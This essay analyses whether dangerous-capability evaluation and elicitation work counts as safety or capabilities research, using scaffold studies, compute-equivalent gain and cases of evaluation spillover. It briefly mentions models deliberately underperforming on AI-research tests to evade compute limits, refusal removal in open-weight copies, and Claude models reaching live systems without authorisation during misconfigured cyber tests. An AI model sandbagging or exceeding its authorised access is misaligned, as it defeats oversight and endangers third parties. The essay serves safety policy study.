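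The phrase "safety evaluation" is a poor guide even when people use it honestly. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm "rather than measuring specific capabilities". That definition excludes the renamed group's work, but it also excludes testing whether a model can break into a network, which is the kind of work in dispute.

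The remedy is to apply the subject test to what the group produces. Its tasks are mathematics problems and coding exercises, and no threat model links them to a harm. ETO's insistence on the main subject is useful because a more careful company might add a page about risk to each report. It also helps to ask which result would be bad news. For the benchmarking group it is a low score, and a high one goes into the launch announcement. A high score on a dangerous-capability test should instead lead to stronger safeguards or a delay. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", presenting ordinary performance gains as safety progress, which is possible because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability.

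Some general benchmarking helps evaluators. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting how much a new model would help a criminal from its scores on public benchmarks, so that researchers need to run trials with people only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. If the evaluation team orders five extra benchmarks for such a forecast, those runs are safety work, but reading five results that the company had already produced for its launch adds no safety work, so the safety share shouldn't rise.

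The subject test is still a useful first sort because strangers can apply it and compare their answers, and people agree more easily on a subject than on an effect. The test is also harder to game once somebody inspects the work. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error in company disclosures to about 6 per cent, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

### Two teams with the same scaffold

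Suppose a product team and an evaluation team in the same company write identical scaffolds. The product team wants an agent that finishes office work, and the evaluation team wants to know whether a gang could use the model to break into networks. A subject test on the code gives both scaffolds the same label, but the purpose test classifies the first as capabilities work and the second as safety work.

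People can misstate their purposes, though, or have several at once. An engineer on the evaluation team may just enjoy building good agents, and a manager may have approved the project because the product team could use the result. An auditor can't observe these motives directly, which is a serious objection to a test based on purpose.

But purposes affect how people organise their work, and auditors can check that. An evaluation team that wants to estimate what the gang could do will write down the gang's skills and budget beforehand, stop improving the scaffold once it matches them, hold back some tasks for the final test and send the score to whoever decides on release. A product team has no reason to stop while customers still notice improvements. If the evaluators keep improving their scaffold for months with no further test planned, their safety purpose is hard to believe. The Frontier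 Model Forum recommends separating the duties of assessment and development teams to make assessments more objective, which also makes purposes easier to check. A company can fake some of this evidence, but if it fixes a threat model, freezes its set-up and reports the score to the decision-maker, it has done most of a real evaluation.

The result of the effect test depends on when each team finishes and who receives the code. Suppose the scaffold raises the number of tasks the office product completes from 50 to 60 in 100, and the product team will finish its own version in June. If the evaluators finish theirs in March and keep it inside the test environment, there is no spillover. If they hand it over in March, customers get the ten-point gain three months early. If they finish in August, handing it over changes nothing. A label assigned in February could therefore be wrong by April.

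Scaffold design seems to have many interlocking parts and many plausible lines of attack, so an evaluator could easily find a trick that product engineers had missed. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, points to questions of this kind in rejecting the argument that safety researchers can discuss AI capabilities freely because specialists have already thought harder about them. A team that claims zero spillover on the similar grounds that product engineers would have had the same ideas anyway should be able to point to an existing scaffold that uses the same trick.

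### Tests of AI research ability

The third hard case is an evaluation team that measures how well models do AI research. Shevlane and colleagues list AI development as a dangerous capability, so the work passes the subject test. It passes the purpose test if the results inform a decision about risk. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal suites of AI research tests.

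The same measurements also show a developer how close it is to something it wants. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI progress using outside benchmarks such as CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded roughly 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Anthropic also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on long tasks for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. These results could serve as a warning to a regulator and as a target for a research manager.

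Elicitation makes this case harder to classify. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, would have auditors track the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust limits on computing power accordingly. Companies might respond by making their models underperform on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests catching this partly by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks. This is sound evaluation practice, but it produces a model that is better at AI research. A developer has far more commercial use for that model than for one tuned to handle pathogens, so whether the tuned copy leaves the test environment matters more here than in any other kind of dangerous-capability evaluation.

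A full effect test would have to weigh the danger that regulators or the company avoided because of the measurement against how much the measurement sped up AI research. Neither can be measured directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the team had done nothing. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem for regulators, who would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research because companies know more than regulators do and most research probably mixes the two.

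The AI Futures Project would prefer to require companies to publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results of the work they count towards a minimum share of computing power for safety. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. This works less well for dangerous-capability evaluation, since a published method for eliciting weapons skills would also help criminals. An alternative that the project considers competitive suits these teams better. Auditors inside the company would check that the computing power goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any resulting insights into its leading models.

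A rough estimate can settle many cases, because the effect test depends only on whether B is greater than S. If auditors find that a scaffold adds nothing to the company's best existing agent on ordinary tasks, and that a release decision depended on the evaluation that used it, they don't need precise figures for B or S. For a model tuned to do AI research, they would need to know who has access to it and what those people use it for. An outside labeller without that information should leave the effect column open.

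## Measuring how much elicitation raises what models can do

To fill in the effect column for a scaffold or a fine-tuned model, an auditor needs to know how much it adds to what people could already get the same model to do. Evaluators usually publish the elicitation gap instead, which was 14 out of 30 tasks in the invented cyber test. Estimating the spillover from that gap would require running the best public scaffold on the same 30 tasks.

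### Revealing and raising

In another invented case, a model solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks with plain prompts and 60 per cent with the best scaffold that other people already have. The evaluation team builds its own scaffold, and the model solves 65 per cent, which is 25 percentage points more than in the plain test. Other people could already reach 20 of those points, so the team only revealed them. The team's scaffold raised the best result anyone can get from the model by the other 5.

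A company deciding whether to release a model needs the 65, but someone estimating capability spillover needs the 5, because using the 25 would overstate the team's contribution fivefold.

Whether a team changed the model's weights doesn't settle whether its elicitation work is safety or capabilities research. A scaffold can let people do something nobody could do before, even though it leaves the weights alone. Training a copy to stop refusing changes the weights, but the copy may do nothing that a determined user couldn't already get from the original.

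The 60 is the hardest number to get right, because the team has to find the best scaffold other people have and make it work. If the team uses a weak public agent that scores 50, it will credit itself with 15 new points instead of 5. This is an easy mistake to make. When METR (2024) ran two open-source agents on its own tasks, both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

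The answer also depends on who the other people are. The gang in the cyber example may manage only 50 per cent, while a leading developer may have a private scaffold that reaches 70 per cent. The team's scaffold would raise the gang's result by 15 points, which is a reason to guard it, but it would not improve the developer's.

Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. If the team runs each scaffold once on 100 separate tasks, a gain from 60 to 65 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The team would need roughly 700 tasks per scaffold to distinguish a 5-point gain from chance. It would need fewer if it ran both scaffolds on the same tasks, but 30 would still be too few to detect a gain of this size.

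### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. To compare gains across tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute, the computing power used to train a model, would have to grow to give the same improvement as a given technique. Researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, add the technique and measure again, then estimate the compute C′ that would have produced the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

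In the invented case, suppose a model trained with ten times the compute scores 60 per cent on plain prompts instead of 40, and scores keep rising by 20 points for each further tenfold increase. A gain of g points is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(g/20). The full 25 points are equivalent to a factor of about 18, which is the product of 10 from the best existing scaffold and 1.8 from the team's own improvement. The team's contribution is therefore equivalent to about 80 per cent more training compute.

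Davidson and colleagues worked from published results. Where they could, they looked for a small model that used a technique and beat a larger model that didn't. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model trained to check answers picked the best. This combination beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

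In other cases they assumed, as in the invented example, that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. A better way of training the checker added 8 points on a test where 200 times the compute added 20, so the gain was equivalent to using about 200^(8/20), or 8, times the compute.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) examines fourteen techniques, including prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and training that teaches a model to use a web browser. It measures each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, though a few techniques made the model about 100 times as expensive to run. AISI's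 elicitation protocol gives a similar range of gains, from five to twenty times.

A labeller shouldn't apply that range to an evaluation team. The range comes from comparing models with and without each technique, so it measures something like the step from 40 to 65 in the invented case. Several of the techniques also came from the developers, who have since made step-by-step reasoning and tool use part of ordinary training.

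Davidson and colleagues also had doubts about the individual estimates, because researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their method look good, and because the factor becomes enormous on any test where more training hardly helps. One maths result was 1.2 million, and they regarded some of the estimates in that group as implausible. The gains can also be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions gave a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions but no gain on many other language tests.

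The measure works worst for agent scaffolds, which take up much of an evaluation team's time. A bare model can't run a program or open a file, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues had enough data for only one type of scaffold, an agent for programming problems, which had a gain of more than 10 at about 80 times the running cost. They suggested comparing different agent designs on the same benchmark, and later researchers have generally done that.

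### What evaluators gained from their own efforts

METR's 2024 study comes closest to supplying all three numbers in the invented case. METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, and did not use any of them while developing its agents. It ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, then kept the best GPT-4 version and improved the scaffold.

GPT-4 solved 5 per cent of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 per cent. METR's improvements, which represented about a year of scaffold development, included more tools, better prompts and a reward model that METR trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. With all of these, the score rose to 38 per cent, but the increase from 30 was not statistically significant.

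OpenAI's training accounts for 25 of the 33 points, and METR's year of work for at most 8. METR compared the effect of OpenAI's training with the effect of moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the previous generation, to GPT-4.

METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to act as an agent, so that model's 5 per cent is probably too low and OpenAI's share too large. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, so a team with full access might have gained more than 8 points. The tasks also had little to do with dangerous abilities, which may be further from what OpenAI had trained for and leave more room for improvement. METR uses the results only for rough predictions of how a tested model would perform after further elicitation.

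A small budget can produce a much larger gain if the starting point is weak. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, mainly at Princeton University, studied how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They tested a mid-sized open model on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, raised the agent's success rate from 58 per cent to above 81 per cent, a relative gain of more than 40 per cent.

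Some of that gain came from allowing more than one attempt. An attacker can reset a puzzle on their own machine as often as they like, but a real network may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues found that under a small budget the main gains came from methods that need such resets. They also found diminishing returns from more attempts and longer runs, and want evaluators to keep increasing both until the score levels off.

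This study mostly revealed ability the model already had. Anyone with $36 and moderate skill could have done the same, so the 58 per cent understated what an attacker could get from the model. The shortfall is like the one in the invented case between the score of 40 and the 60 that other people can reach.

OpenAI spent far more on a similar question before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins et al. (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods to make copies of the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

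The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and using a web browser, and the copy still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Other developers' open models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

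The training barely improved hacking performance. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model never refused the cyber tasks. Training on 264 puzzles slightly raised scores on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. Other elicitation methods added no more than four points. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which OpenAI's earlier training had already tried to fix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), neither copy reached the company's "High" danger threshold.

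How much of OpenAI's work counts as raising the model's capabilities depends on the attacker. Many people could have trained out the refusals, as users had already done with other open models they published. The specialised biology training took methods, data and money that few groups have, so it was beyond a gang but perhaps not a state. Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival models the same training, so their copy's small lead over those models may come from the extra training and not from a better starting model.

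UK AISI's cyber tests are relevant to the effects of both better scaffolds and larger token allowances. According to the trade association techUK, the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that better scaffolding consistently improves scores on these tests. A more recent edition estimates the length of cyber task that each model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

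Although UK AISI used a simple scaffold and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite, which run to 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate the length of task the models could handle. A more sophisticated scaffold could have raised success rates on the longest tasks very little.

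### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

METR's result was for GPT-4, and developers have since trained their models heavily to work as agents. Several studies in 2026 tested whether elaborate scaffolds, which some researchers call harnesses, still help.

METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It measured time horizons, meaning how long a task a model can handle. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5 per cent. METR then gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the result barely changed.

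Companies build these products for people who check in on the work, whereas the models in METR's tests work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR also described its connection to the two products as "rough around the edges", so the products might do somewhat better if they were connected more carefully.

*SWE-Serve* (2026) found much the same on 53 engineering tasks. With a minimal scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5 per cent of the tasks. In their developers' own products, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8 per cent.

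The most thorough comparison is in machine-learning engineering, which is close to the AI research ability that evaluation teams also test. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave each system the same model, hardware and 24 hours. By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code directly, instead of writing a whole program in one reply. Further additions gave no statistically significant improvement.

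Some additions may have lowered performance. A single agent reached the level of a human medal-winner on 55.7 per cent of 14 tasks. The figure fell to 45.2 per cent when the agent was encouraged to delegate work to helpers, and it was 33.3 per cent for three agents that could message one another. The single agent also matched or beat four elaborate open-source scaffolds with every leading model. One of the four scored higher only with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and the margins of error overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that developers' training now does what hand-built scaffolds used to do.

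Their conclusion fits an earlier study, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold on 50 bug-fixing tasks, using the same model throughout. Brilliantov and colleagues report that the releases brought no statistically significant improvement.

Other results show large scaffold effects. *Beyond the Model* (2026) analyzes a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The best and worst scaffolds for one model differ by 19.4 points, almost as much as the 22.8-point difference between Claude models in one scaffold. However, the leaderboard entries come from different teams with different budgets, and the paper's own experiments suggest that in bug fixing, complex scaffolds mainly make up for weaker models.

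*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides stronger contrary evidence, because Starace fixed the predictions in advance. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files, and expected the most capable models to be the least sensitive to the scaffold. But on the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from structured scaffolds. Its accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points if attempts that failed because of a software fault count as wrong. The difference for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

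Part of these differences may come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. With it on, the models might have done some of the scaffolds' planning themselves, which would have narrowed the differences. Even a difference of 14 points would matter to a company whose danger threshold lies between the two scores, so evaluators can't assume that one scaffold is enough.

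Scaffolds may also help more on unfamiliar tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested agents on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark games. A small general change to the prompt raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points, at a higher running cost. A scaffold built specially for the games kept its advantage even with the strongest configuration.

These results are compatible if scaffolds help most where developers have trained their models least. Developers train their models on coding for commercial reasons, and a plain scaffold does about as well as an elaborate one on coding tasks. Elaborate scaffolds have more room to improve results on unfamiliar games and with weaker models.

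### Developers' training and the next model

Critics of evaluation teams argue that evaluators who are poor at elicitation miss what a model can do and spread false confidence, while those who are good at it improve AI systems in public. Defenders of METR replied in 2025 that its elicitation had produced far smaller gains than OpenAI's training, and smaller gains than METR could have had by waiting about six months for better-trained models.

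One test of the reply is whether an old model with the best scaffold matches a new model with a plain one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench Verified scores that allow a rough comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 per cent of the bugs with a minimal scaffold and 63.7 per cent with its developer's scaffold, a gain of 10.9 points. Claude Opus 4.7 later solved 82 per cent with the minimal scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro gained 2 points from its developer's scaffold, while moving to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 4.6 points with no change of scaffold.

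On this benchmark, better scaffolds raised scores less than newer models did. However, the scores come from different sources, and the benchmark is old enough that some of its bugs may have entered training data. UK AISI found a similarly large change on its own software tasks. The best models it tested completed hour-long tasks less than 5 per cent of the time in late 2023 and more than 40 per cent of the time by its first trends report. Even a 10-point gain from a scaffold is small by comparison.

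The reply is weaker on false confidence. METR's small gain shows what one team achieved with limited access to GPT-4, but it doesn't rule out larger gains from the untried tricks that worried Barnes. Reasoning models released from late 2024 showed that further reinforcement learning could draw much more out of existing models than most prompts or scaffolds had. An outside evaluator using a public interface couldn't have discovered this, because the gain came from training on a scale that only developers could manage.

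*TRACE* (2026) shows the same difference on a smaller scale. An agent tested on customer-service work began with a pass rate of 32.9 per cent. Optimising its prompts raised the rate to 39.6 per cent, where it levelled off. Training the model on the particular skills it lacked raised the rate to 48.2 per cent, so prompting alone had not brought out everything a developer could get from the model.

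How much elicitation adds beyond developers' training also depends on the field. An evaluation team adds little in coding, because it mostly repeats work the developer has already done with more money. Developers have done less in biology, where OpenAI's own tests produced their largest gains. Evaluation teams are therefore more likely to raise ability in fields with little commercial use, where the spillover into general AI progress is small but a leak would be more dangerous.

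AISI suggests that elicitation experiments may also be an inexpensive way to forecast what later models will do. If the next model scores roughly the evaluators' 65 per cent with plain prompts, the ability behind the 5 new points would have arrived anyway, and the team brought it forward by a few months.

### Which methods reveal and which raise

The table sorts the common methods by their usual result. "Reveal" means that the gain was probably within other people's reach already.

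| Method | Usual result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty tools and unclear instructions | Reveals | Any serious user would make the same repairs |
| Removing refusals | Reveals | Users had already published versions of open models that don't refuse |
| Allowing more tokens or attempts | Reveals, up to what the attacker can afford | Wei and colleagues spent less than $36 |
| Building a general scaffold for a model already trained as an agent | Reveals | METR and Brilliantov and colleagues found little or no gain over simple scaffolds |
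| Building a special scaffold for unfamiliar tasks | Can raise | The special scaffold for the ARC-AGI-3 games kept its lead with the strongest configuration |
| Fine-tuning on expert material for a particular task | Most likely to raise | In *TRACE*, training continued to help after prompting had levelled off |

A team can move from revealing what a model can do to raising it within one project. Suppose a team fixes its tools in the first week, matches the best public scaffold in the second, and then spends two months on its own design. Most of the score gain comes from the first two weeks, but most of the spillover comes from the next two months. The final report will probably give only the first and last scores. If the team records its score each week and runs the best public scaffold once, it can show when it surpassed that scaffold.

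Removing refusals doesn't always belong in the "reveal" row. If a model's weights are open, anyone with the skill can train a copy that complies. Outsiders can't do this when the company keeps the model on its own servers, although they may find prompts that get round some refusals. In that case, a compliant copy inside the company is more useful to a thief than the public model. Making the copy still doesn't raise ability in the sense that matters for AI progress, since the company's own researchers could already use the model without its safeguards.

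Fine-tuning is the hardest method to classify from outside because its results vary so much. OpenAI's specialised training produced a clear gain in biology, mostly because the model refused less and could browse, and almost none in hacking. To separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of training on the dangerous task, a team needs to compare the specialised model with a copy trained only to stop refusing, like the one Wallace and colleagues made. If the two score about the same, the specialised training has added little, however expensive it was.

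The team should also run both copies on ordinary tasks. Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking had general causes, such as giving up too soon. If a team had managed to fix those through training, its copy would probably have become better at office work too, and a developer would have had good reason to want it.

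## Following where methods and results spread

The tuned copy in that example could speed up AI progress only if it left the test environment or somebody reused what the team learned in making it. Evaluators have worried about this from the start. Shevlane and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with a list of hazards that evaluation work creates.

Much of the list concerns dangerous skills reaching the wrong people. Publishing a result may show that a new kind of attack is possible, which can be enough to make others pursue it. Shevlane and colleagues recall a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could work. Others can also fine-tune their own models on the evaluators' test data or copy the evaluators' elicitation techniques. The paper urges particular caution over techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.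 When training a dangerous model would itself be a research contribution, the paper compares it to gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter a virus in ways that can make it more dangerous.

Scores on dangerous tasks tend to rise with general ability, so a developer that sees a rival's scores before the rival's model is released may learn that it is falling behind, hurry its own release and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers could mainly tell each other about alignment problems, report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, and share the details only at deployment.

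Tests can also do harm while they run. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) describes three cyber evaluations in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation because a third-party test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet.

Evaluation work can speed up AI progress, which is a separate risk from an escaped agent hurting people. Companies can build the evaluators' scaffolds into their products, developers can train on the test tasks or use them as targets, other groups can copy the techniques, and the results can attract investment and spur rivals. The public evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

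### Scaffolds in products

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which scans a company's source code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches for a person to approve. Anthropic said the product builds on more than a year of research into Claude's cyber abilities. Its Frontier Red Team had entered Claude in capture-the-flag contests, worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on defending critical infrastructure, and refined the model's ability to find and patch real flaws. The company wrote that Claude's defensive abilities "have improved substantially as a result".

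By Anthropic's own account, its cyber testing led to a product that finds vulnerabilities. Cloudwards reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Security* that the product launched two weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 found 500 previously unknown flaws. It adds that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, had told Axios earlier that month that the company was considering new tools to hunt for vulnerabilities.

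It is less clear what the tests contributed to the product. Anthropic credits the whole year's work without separating the contests, which measure ability, from refining the model's skill at patching, which is closer to product development. The company built the product on Claude Code, its general coding agent, so the evaluators' scaffolds may have contributed little code. The evaluators may instead have passed on knowledge, such as which prompts work, which false alarms to expect, and that the model was good enough to sell. Opus 4.6 was also a new model, and better training probably accounts for some of the 500 finds.

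The link to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's larger programme for finding software flaws with outside organisations, is more circumstantial. The programme depends on the skill the red team had been testing, and Anthropic has extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

Some of this spillover lowers risk. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 additional fixes, more than 20 times its monthly average, in its April 2026 release with help from Claude Mythos Preview. A labeller who applies the effect test should count these fixes as a benefit and then ask how much the same skill would help attackers. A security scanner probably does little for general AI progress except bring in revenue.

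### Tasks as training material and targets

The best-known case of a developer gaining access to test tasks involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that wasn't meant to test for danger. It was created by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

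Epoch AI also needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying.

OpenAI therefore got about 250 hard problems with answers that software can check, the form reinforcement learning needs. A statement from Epoch AI's staff in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI has denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders have little evidence beyond these assurances.

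The 50 held-back problems offer a weak check. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI has and 30 per cent of the other 50 (both figures invented). That gap could still be due to chance, because with so few held-back problems it would have to exceed about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A developer can use a test to guide its research without training on it, for example by comparing two training methods and keeping the one that produces the higher score. This may be more useful than training on the problems, since 250 examples are few for modern training. In the gpt-oss experiments, training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved the model. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems from Epoch AI, which suggests that it found the first set useful for something.

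A developer that pays for 300 break-in tasks and owns them could later use them to improve its coding agent. A dangerous-capability evaluation team can prevent this in its contract by keeping the answers, or at least by getting a written promise that the developer won't use the tasks this way.

The software used to run tests can also produce training data. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, described a scaffold called Naptime that gives a model the tools of a human security researcher. They noted that people can work in the same environment to generate successful examples for fine-tuning. They did not say that Google had done this.

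### Techniques that others copy

Naptime is also a good example of an elicitation technique that anyone could copy. In CyberSecEval 2, Meta had tested whether language models could find and exploit flaws in small programs, and had concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. The test gave the model a program's source code and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no room to reason. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically hard, because human researchers guess, test and try again.

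In Naptime, Glazunov and Brand let the model write out its reasoning, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, and had software check whether each attempt worked. On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. With Meta's prompt, Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 in one attempt and 0.20 in 20. With Naptime, the model scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten, so much more of the gain came from the scaffold than from repeated tries. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, gained mainly from one added sentence asking it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, which raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

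Results on a harder group of tests show why such gains need checking. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with Naptime, against a previous best of 0.24 for any model. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs contained an easy way to cause a crash, one Meta hadn't intended. Once they removed it, the model scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt, with 20 attempts and the same improved crash detection in both cases.

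Project Zero published Naptime's design principles, and Google went on using the approach. Willison (2024) reports that a successor called Big Sleep found an unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for its developers to fix it before release. Project Zero had been building the framework since mid-2023 to automate its own work, so the tool was in development before the evaluation and stayed in use after it. Labelling Naptime by purpose would have given one answer when it was finding bugs and another when it was correcting Meta's benchmark.

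Anthropic's red team has also written publicly about techniques. Its blog describes a toolkit that let models with no fine-tuning for hacking carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines.

Neither case shows another developer copying the method, though, and a lack of confirmed cases would prove little because companies rarely say where their ideas came from. Finding the same technique in two places doesn't prove copying either. Many months after GPT-3's release, researchers showed that asking a model to reason step by step greatly improved its answers, and Shevlane and colleagues cite this as an ability the field had overlooked. But according to Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), several people had found the trick independently within two months of the release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the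 model. Tracing the technique's spread from the most famous paper would therefore give the wrong history.

The best-documented borrowing in the Naptime case is the evaluation's use of published research. Glazunov and Brand cite work on step-by-step reasoning and software agents to support their design.

### Results that attract money or spur rivals

Companies use evaluation results to sell products. On its page about defence, Anthropic uses a chart of red-team results, in which only Mythos Preview took full control of the target system, to argue that customers need new security tools. *Against credulous AI hype* goes further and advises readers to treat model releases and their documentation as advertising aimed mainly at customers and investors. On that view, a frightening test score is good publicity because it also shows that the model is powerful.

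It is much harder to show that a score changed anyone's investment. *Anthropic brings ‘frontier cybersecurity’ to Claude Code as cyber stocks slide* (Sawers, 2026) links the product launch to falling share prices at security companies. If the launch caused the fall, investors were reacting to a product that grew partly out of red-team work. But selling shares in Anthropic's possible competitors isn't the same as investing in AI, and share prices fall for many reasons.

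The evidence that evaluation results spur rival developers is weaker still. Shevlane and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but give no example of it happening. A developer that hurried a release after seeing a competitor's scores would be unlikely to admit it, and by 2026 the leading companies were racing for so many other reasons that an outsider could hardly isolate the effect of one report.

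### Christiano's case for sharing

Publishing evaluation results could be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI progress somewhat. Christiano, who had co-written the 2023 paper on hazards, argued this the same year at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, though he was giving his own view. ARC Evals was about to describe its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or the details of its agents, and he thought it should eventually share much more.

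He had in mind tasks, test results, descriptions of what agents do well and badly, and small improvements in agent design where evaluators can't easily separate them from the results. He argued that a broad understanding of what AI can do lowers risk, because developers who underestimate their models won't take enough precautions, and governments respond mostly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought a realistic increase in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. But better information may also speed up AI development by attracting investment and helping researchers choose what to work on. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from this acceleration.

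He thought the downside was small partly because faster progress now may mean slower progress later. In 2023 developers were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he worried that they might be spending only millions on agents. If so, anyone who spent more on agents could easily improve them, and making those improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on.

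He also thought a later day is worth about two days now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. By that estimate, losing one day now and gaining half a day later cancel out.

The same calculation works with other guesses. If r is the number of days given back and v is how many present days a later day is worth, the net effect of one day's acceleration is r × v − 1 present days. A negative result means a loss of useful time.

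| Days given back, r | Worth of a later day, v | Net effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | Christiano's central guesses |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 | The top of his range for r |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | The bottom of his range for r |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 | Attention from governments grows much faster |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | The most valuable days have already begun |
| −0.2 | 2 | −1.4 | Early work speeds up later work as well (invented figure) |

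Powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner under his central guesses. The trade comes out even only because the days differ in value.

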